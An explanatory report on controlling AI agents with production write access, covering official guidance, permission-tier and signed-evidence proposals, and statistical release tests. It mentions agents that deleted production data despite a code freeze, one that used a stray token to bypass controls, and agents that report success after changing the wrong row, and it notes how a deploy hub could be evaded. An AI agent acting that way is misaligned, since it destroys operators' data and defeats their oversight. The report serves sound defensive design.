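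One argument is that companies don't need special rules for agents, because least privilege, backups and change reviews already limit what any program can do. The Replit, Kiro and PocketOS incidents support this, because ordinary measures such as separate databases and narrower permissions would have prevented the damage.

Official bodies partly agree. The six agencies advise companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks because agents are still IT systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in August 2026 that many uses of agents fit existing methods of delegating access. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. These apply whether an attacker or an agent finds a stray key.

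The reply is weaker on how much freedom an agent has earned. Ordinary change reviews approve individual changes, not a system that will choose thousands of changes itself. Existing controls therefore seem sufficient for limiting damage, provided companies use them, but they offer little help in deciding when to promote an agent to the next stage. The six agencies' guidance doesn't settle that question either.

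### Singapore, NIST and OWASP

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has the most detailed official framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). NIST is still developing its standards. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, has an industry list of the top ten risks for agents. The table shows the status of each in early December 2026.

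| Scheme | Status | What it asks before write access | Beta products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies | Published guidance; voluntary | Low-risk tasks, least privilege and phased access | No separate rule |
| Singapore | Version 1.5, updated in June 2026; voluntary | A strict need for write access to sensitive tables; testing; approval for irreversible actions | No rule based on labels, but a warning about one immature product |
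| NIST | Drafts, blog posts and voluntary practices | No set conditions yet | No separate rule yet |
| OWASP | Published list for 2026; voluntary | Risks to plan for, but no stages | No separate rule |

Singapore launched the first version of its framework in January, and IMDA has since revised it using feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

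IMDA is more specific about databases than the six agencies are. It advises companies not to give an agent write access to tables in sensitive databases "unless strictly required". It prefers access controls to written instructions, and it wants testers to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the controls work. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves, though this wouldn't have helped Amazon's engineer, whose own role was too broad.

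IMDA also suggests measuring whether approval gates still work by tracking how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It says very few rejections may mean that people are approving actions out of habit. Planting a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its study of permission prompts, would help show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

Two of the framework's case studies show staged access in practice. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began introducing coding agents in October 2025. At first, it allowed only its own employees to use them, only on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a way to reach approved tools from a sandbox. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case study, extends access to other government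 agencies and then to contractors. GovTech's stages set limits on users, tools and systems, so it can relax one limit while keeping the others.

The other case is Dayos, a software company that sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person can realistically review them. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and may not touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments. The weak point is the sorting, because Dayos puts "access requests" in the automated group and "permission modifications" in the forbidden one, and granting someone access can be both.

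The closest thing to an official rule about beta products is IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that its developers launched with limited security controls. IMDA advises against using it unmodified in mission-critical environments, citing its lack of maturity. This advice is based on the condition of the software, so it would still apply if a developer removed the word "beta". IMDA also advises companies to check what a supplier's contract promises on security and performance, and to reconsider the deployment if there are gaps. This is relevant to beta clauses because a liability limit of $1,000 for an agent with write access to a valuable database would be a large gap.

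IMDA also advises companies to define which events trigger a new review of a product they have already approved. It suggests that a model update or a change in autonomy may require a full review. Such a rule would have prompted a new review of Claude Code when auto mode became the default.

NIST's programme is at a much earlier stage. It began in February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, in which NIST promised guidelines in the following months. In a concept paper the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST NCCoE asked companies how they identify agents and which standards they need, but set no requirements. NIST was still publishing blog posts on the subject in late October, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). On 9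 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December. Classifying attacks does little to prevent accidents like Lemkin's and Crane's, which involved no attacker.

The most practical US document so far is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. PocketOS's deletion would probably qualify, because the agent started on a staging task and then deleted production data. One of the ten voluntary practices is to verify and strengthen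 containment before the agent resumes work, which amounts to a deployment gate after a failure.

The six agencies include OWASP's list among their further resources and recommend OWASP's work for a narrower purpose, threat modelling, in which a team sets out how a system could fail or be attacked before deploying it. A team preparing the patching agent could, for example, examine the risk of privilege abuse by searching the ten servers for forgotten keys that the agent might find. The agencies caution that OWASP's older list for language models may miss dangers specific to agents, so the team should use the newer one.

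## Research proposals for permission tiers and release tests

Official advice on phased deployment leaves each company to decide how much evidence an agent needs before it moves to the next stage. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to decide, but they have barely tested them. The most thoroughly tested is the statistical release gate in *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026). No agent's pass rate fell during its 7,605 trials, so they don't show whether the gate would catch an agent that had got worse. The other proposals are a permission table that exists only as a design, a signed-evidence scheme with a proof of concept, and an autonomy rating that ExxonMobil staff have applied to two of the company's own systems.

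Even a perfect score on a statistical release test would not be enough to allow an agent to make deletions in production, because an agent can pass 300 trials in a row and still have a failure rate of about 1 in 100.

### Tiers by action and environment

An agent's freedom can depend on both the type of action and the environment. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) applies this idea to Kubernetes, widely used software that runs applications across a group of servers.

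| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Runs automatically | Runs automatically | Runs automatically |
| Propose a change | Runs automatically | Runs automatically | Runs automatically, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Runs automatically | Runs and notifies someone | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

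Two separate systems enforce the table. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks the details of each request, because the same command can scale an application to three copies or to zero, which takes it offline. Kubernetes then checks the request again before carrying it out. If an agent finds a stray token and bypasses the gateway, much as PocketOS's agent went straight to Railway's API, Kubernetes still checks the request.

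Suppose customers are getting errors at an online checkout, and the agent proposes restarting the service. The gateway holds the request and shows an engineer the exact command and a preview of its effect. The engineer's approval covers only that command and soon expires. A limit on repeated actions also stops the agent from repeatedly restarting the checkout when the fault is in a database. Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm because they don't require an attacker.

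The published sample rules don't fully match the table. The table lets an agent restart an application in development without approval, but the sample gateway rules would block this because they permit restarts only in production. The sample Kubernetes rule blocks deletions in every environment, but it covers only two kinds of application and no storage volumes, so it would not have protected a volume like PocketOS's. Narasimha describes the samples as illustrative and lists inconsistency between rules as a remaining risk. The paper analyzes four attacks only in theory and reports no measurements.

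The tiers also apply to only one action at a time. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that a series of permitted actions can add up to a change that nobody authorised. For example, an agent might shorten the time a company keeps its backups and later overwrite some old records. An engineer might approve either change as routine, but together they could make those records unrecoverable. Tallam proposes rules that account for the agent's earlier actions in a session. So far Tallam has tested only the software that applies the rules, not a complete system with a live agent.

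### Rating capability apart from permission

A company can trust an agent's abilities and still limit what it does. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate abilities and permissions on separate scales in *Separating Capability from Permission*.

| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Permission: what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when someone calls it | Carry out single tasks that a person starts |
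| 2 | Reason about a problem and advise | Recommend actions that people carry out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a set task | Carry out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Run an operation and adapt to changes | Run an operation within agreed policies, without routine human involvement |

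The capability rating sets the highest permission level that reviewers may consider. Reviewers then choose a level at which the company can accept the risk. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

One of ExxonMobil's agents repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent sends one sub-agent to find the missing data and another to read the logs for the cause. A third then starts a backfill job to reload the missing data. Each sub-agent has a capability rating of 3, but the whole system gets a 4 because it can plan and complete the work from a general goal.

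ExxonMobil permits the system to operate only at level 3, because an unsupervised backfill could corrupt other systems that use the data or introduce errors that nobody notices. At this level, a person approves the important actions and can step in. Zheng and colleagues also justify level 3 by saying that the repairs are reversible and people can check them against the original data. This is reasonable if someone notices an error quickly, but less convincing if a silent error has already spread into other systems, because restoring the first database won't correct decisions people made using the bad data.

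A second ExxonMobil system advises engineers on oil and gas wells. It has a capability rating of 3 but a permission level of 2, partly because engineers can't undo a bad choice of equipment once the equipment is inside a well. These examples show that a company can use the two scales. Zheng and colleagues don't compare error rates with and without them, so there is no evidence yet that the scales prevent accidents.

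When a vendor changes a product's defaults, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, separate ratings would let a company using the product keep its own permission level until it had reviewed the change.

### CAGE-1's readiness levels

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) uses a single scale that combines an agent's permissions with the controls around it. At level 0, the agent stays in a sandbox. At level 1, it can retrieve and summarise approved information, and at level 2 it can prepare actions for a person to approve. At level 3, it carries out limited actions itself within enforced and monitored boundaries. Level 4 adds continuous monitoring, regular reviews and records detailed enough to reconstruct each decision.

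AWS DevOps Agent roughly fits level 2, because a person approves every change. Claude Code in auto mode carries out many actions itself, so it would need the controls of level 3. Whether it has them depends partly on the customer's setup.

Sure also scores 12 aspects of an agent deployment, such as authority, tool safety and behaviour after a failure. A score of 2 means the company has documented a control, and a 3 means software enforces it. High-risk aspects need at least a 3 before production. The code freeze Lemkin typed into Replit would have scored 2 at most, since nothing outside the model enforced it.

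In one of Sure's invented examples, an agent proposes restarting part of a production system. The controlled version of the agent checks its authority, how much the restart could affect, and whether the company permits changes at that time. It gets approval for a high-impact restart and creates a record before acting. The scores elsewhere in the report that show large improvements under CAGE-1 are also invented.

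CAGE-1 is better for checking whether a control works, while Zheng and colleagues' separate scales are better for explaining why a capable agent should have little access. A company could use both, but neither specifies how many successful tasks justify moving an agent up a level.

### Signed evidence before a deployment

Software can check many of the conditions for a deployment without relying on the agent's own report. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that an agent collect attestations, which are signed statements that particular conditions hold. The agent has no credential for deploying to production. A separate service, the hub, controls deployment and works as follows:

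1. The agent asks to deploy a change. The hub creates a random identifier for the request and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent takes the identifier to the testing system, the code review system and the security scanner. Each checks its own records and signs a statement containing its result, the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent gives the statements to the hub, which checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and makes sure that no statement is missing.
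4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the results. In the example, the tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code. The change also needs two approvals, no unresolved review comments and no critical or high-severity security flaws.
5. If the change meets every condition, the hub deploys it or gives the agent a token for that action alone. The hub records its decision and the evidence in a log that exposes later tampering.

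The agent can't forge a test result because it doesn't have the testing system's private key, and it can't reuse an old result because that result carries a different identifier. Somebody deployed the change behind Amazon's retail outage on 5 March 2026 without the formal approval process, and a hub like this could have stopped it. But the hub works only if there is no other way to deploy, and a forgotten production key would let an agent bypass it.

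A valid signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. If the tests miss a fault, the testing system will sign a passing result for bad code. Conditions can also change between the check and the deployment, although a short expiry time reduces this risk. In the published example, the signed test result identifies the request but not the version of the code. Unless the request itself fixes the version, an agent could get one version tested and deploy another.

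The same method could protect deletions. Before deleting a volume, for example, the hub could require a signed statement that another system had restored a recent backup. The company must decide which actions need such evidence, and each check adds delay. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept but reports no measurements of the delay or the errors prevented.

### AgentAssay's statistical gate

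Ordinary software tests usually give the same result each time, while an agent may pass a test once and fail it on the next attempt. AgentAssay therefore runs each test scenario many times and returns one of three decisions:

- **Deploy** if every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour.
- **Block** if any scenario fails.
- **Manual review** if no scenario fails but the evidence is inconclusive or the coverage is too low.

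The team chooses seven settings in advance. The values in the table come from Bhardwaj's examples and recommendations.

| Setting | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Accepted chance of failing an agent that is good enough | 5% |
| β | Accepted chance of missing a real decline | 10% |
| δ | Smallest decline worth detecting | 10 percentage points |
| θ | Lowest acceptable pass rate | 90% |
| C_min | Lowest acceptable test coverage | Team's choice |
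| n_max | Most trials per scenario | 30 |
| t_max | Time limit | Team's choice |

Coverage combines five measures, including how many of the agent's tools and decision paths the tests exercised. The score can be high even when the tests miss something important. If they exercise nine of an agent's ten tools but not the one that deletes databases, its tool coverage is 90%.

AgentAssay calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate, which is a range of true pass rates that fit the results. The scenario passes if the whole range is at or above the required minimum, and fails if the whole range is below it. Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. After 50 trials, the range is about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive, and it is still inconclusive after 100. After 200 trials, the lower end reaches about 85.1% and the scenario passes, with 20 failures. That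 failure rate might be acceptable for sorting support tickets, but it would be much too high for changing customer records.

The gate compares a new agent version's results with the old version's and reports a failure only if the decline is statistically significant and at least as large as the threshold δ. This prevents chance variation from blocking a release, but a new version that is just as dangerous as the old one can pass.

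The recommended limit of 30 trials also seems too low to detect a decline of 15 percentage points, although Bhardwaj says it is adequate. By the paper's formula, a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 75% requires about 106 trials of each version. A team that stops at 30 is likely to get many inconclusive results, which people may start approving out of habit.

The experiments used five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, and cost $227. Stopping early once the evidence was clear reduced the average number of trials from 100 to 22. The tasks were short, averaging roughly 100 to 560 tokens (pieces of text) per trial depending on the model, so they were much simpler than repairing a live system.

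All the agents passed every trial, so the pass-rate test had no decline to detect. AgentAssay also compares patterns such as which tools an agent uses and how many steps it takes. Bhardwaj reports that this comparison detected 86% of behavioural changes, though the figure is 79% in another passage. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments that deliberately make agents worse. Until those results appear, AgentAssay is a plausible but unproven safeguard with working software.

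### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of failing each trial, and the trials are independent and representative of its live work. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that *n* trials without a failure can't rule out with 95% confidence. For large *n*, this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

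Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in a drug trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The table applies the exact formula to an agent that makes 2,000 writes a month.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them from live writes | Expected failures per month at that rate |
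|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About a day | 100 |
| 1% | 299 | 4 or 5 days | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 weeks | 2 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 15 months | 0.2 |

After 300 clean trials, a company can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a month of 2,000 writes would include about 20 failures. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model can cost $5 to $15, so the 30,000 or so trials needed to be as confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 could cost $150,000 to $450,000.

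Some promotion rules require far less evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that widens an agent's permissions after ten clean approvals. Ten successes are too few to distinguish a very reliable agent from a quite unreliable one. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 25.9%, though if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next action fails is about 8.3%.

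A low failure rate per action can also add up to a high risk over time. At one failure in 10,000 writes, the agent has an 18% chance of at least one failure in a month and a 91% chance in a year. The company would need about 1.4 million trials without a failure to be confident that the chance over a year was at most 5%.

The record also has to include every attempt, because reporting only a successful one would be very misleading. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If its developers repeat the whole test ten times without changing anything, there is about a 40% chance that it will pass at least once.

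Researchers are developing methods that need fewer trials. These methods estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad result, then use the pattern to predict rarer failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to reliably forecast the risk on the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) made forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, but did not study what happens when live queries differ from the test queries. This is a serious limitation for agents in production.

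### When the trials don't resemble live work

Repeating the same tasks can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a company runs 30 tasks ten times each. If the agent's success depends almost entirely on the task, the results are closer to 30 independent trials than to 300. The failure rate on new tasks could then be nearly 10%, not 1%.

Test environments may also lack the conditions that cause accidents. If the environment has no stray token like the one PocketOS's agent found, an agent could pass thousands of trials without revealing that danger. Tests should therefore include broken credentials, misleading names and old keys with harmless targets. Because testers choose these cases deliberately, the results show how the agent handles known dangers but don't directly give its failure rate in normal use.

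A trial with no reported failures counts as clean only if someone would have noticed one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they draw conclusions from a report of zero harms. Similarly, an agent can report success after changing the wrong row, so its operators need to compare the database before and after the task instead of relying on the agent's report.

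Past approvals are a poor substitute for trials too. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that they show how often the agent fails under human review, while the company needs to know how often it fails without review. Engineers may give clearer instructions or correct a plan before approving it. A better record would keep the agent's original proposal and count it as a failure if an engineer had to correct it, even if the final change was fine.

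Long tasks add further assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical limits on whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task, and warns that these limits can change substantially when their assumptions change. A company should therefore state its assumptions beside any failure rate it uses to justify more access.

### When the model is updated

Evidence about one version of an agent doesn't automatically apply to the next. Bhardwaj describes a hypothetical agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right department on Monday, but only 71% on Wednesday, after its provider silently updates the model. A change to the agent's instructions or tools can have a similar effect.

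Frequent updates make rare failures harder to rule out. If an agent makes 2,000 writes a month and its model changes every month, live use provides at most about 2,000 trials of each version. Even a month without failures can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 670. Beta products often change faster than generally available ones, so evidence of their reliability may go out of date sooner.

AgentAssay can reuse earlier results to shorten a new test, but its normal error limits hold only if the old and new versions have similar pass rates. After a major update, the company can't assume that similarity, because the test is supposed to establish it. The safer approach is to keep production on a fixed model version, test the new one separately and move the agent back to an earlier permission stage until it passes. If the vendor can change the model without notice, the company should keep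 permissions narrow enough that it could tolerate an untested version.

### Restrictions for rare, irreversible errors

The acceptable failure rate depends on the cost of each failure. Suppose an agent labels customer records, and each wrong label costs $50 to find and correct. At a failure rate of 1%, 2,000 writes a month would lead to 20 errors and $1,000 in repairs, which the company might accept. If each failure instead deleted a database and cost $500,000, even one failure in 10,000 writes would cost an average of $100,000 a month at the same volume.

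More testing can reduce this uncertainty, but removing the agent's permission to delete the database addresses the danger with much less effort. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly argues that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, require stricter limits than reversible ones.

A permission rule is also easier to test than a model's judgement, because the database host should refuse a forbidden deletion every time. A tester can try each known route to deletion and repeat the tests whenever the permissions change. This doesn't require 30,000 trials, but the tester could still miss a route.

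The company can then use statistical tests for the writes it still allows. If it can easily reverse a mistaken label, 300 or 3,000 clean trials may be enough to remove the approval prompt for labelling. Deletions can remain a job for a person with a separate credential.

An agent that can't delete records can still destroy information by overwriting it. For example, an agent with permission to update a customer table could blank out every email address without deleting a row. A company can limit how many rows the agent may change at once and which columns it may edit. The company also needs to keep the old values in a history that the agent's credential can't alter.
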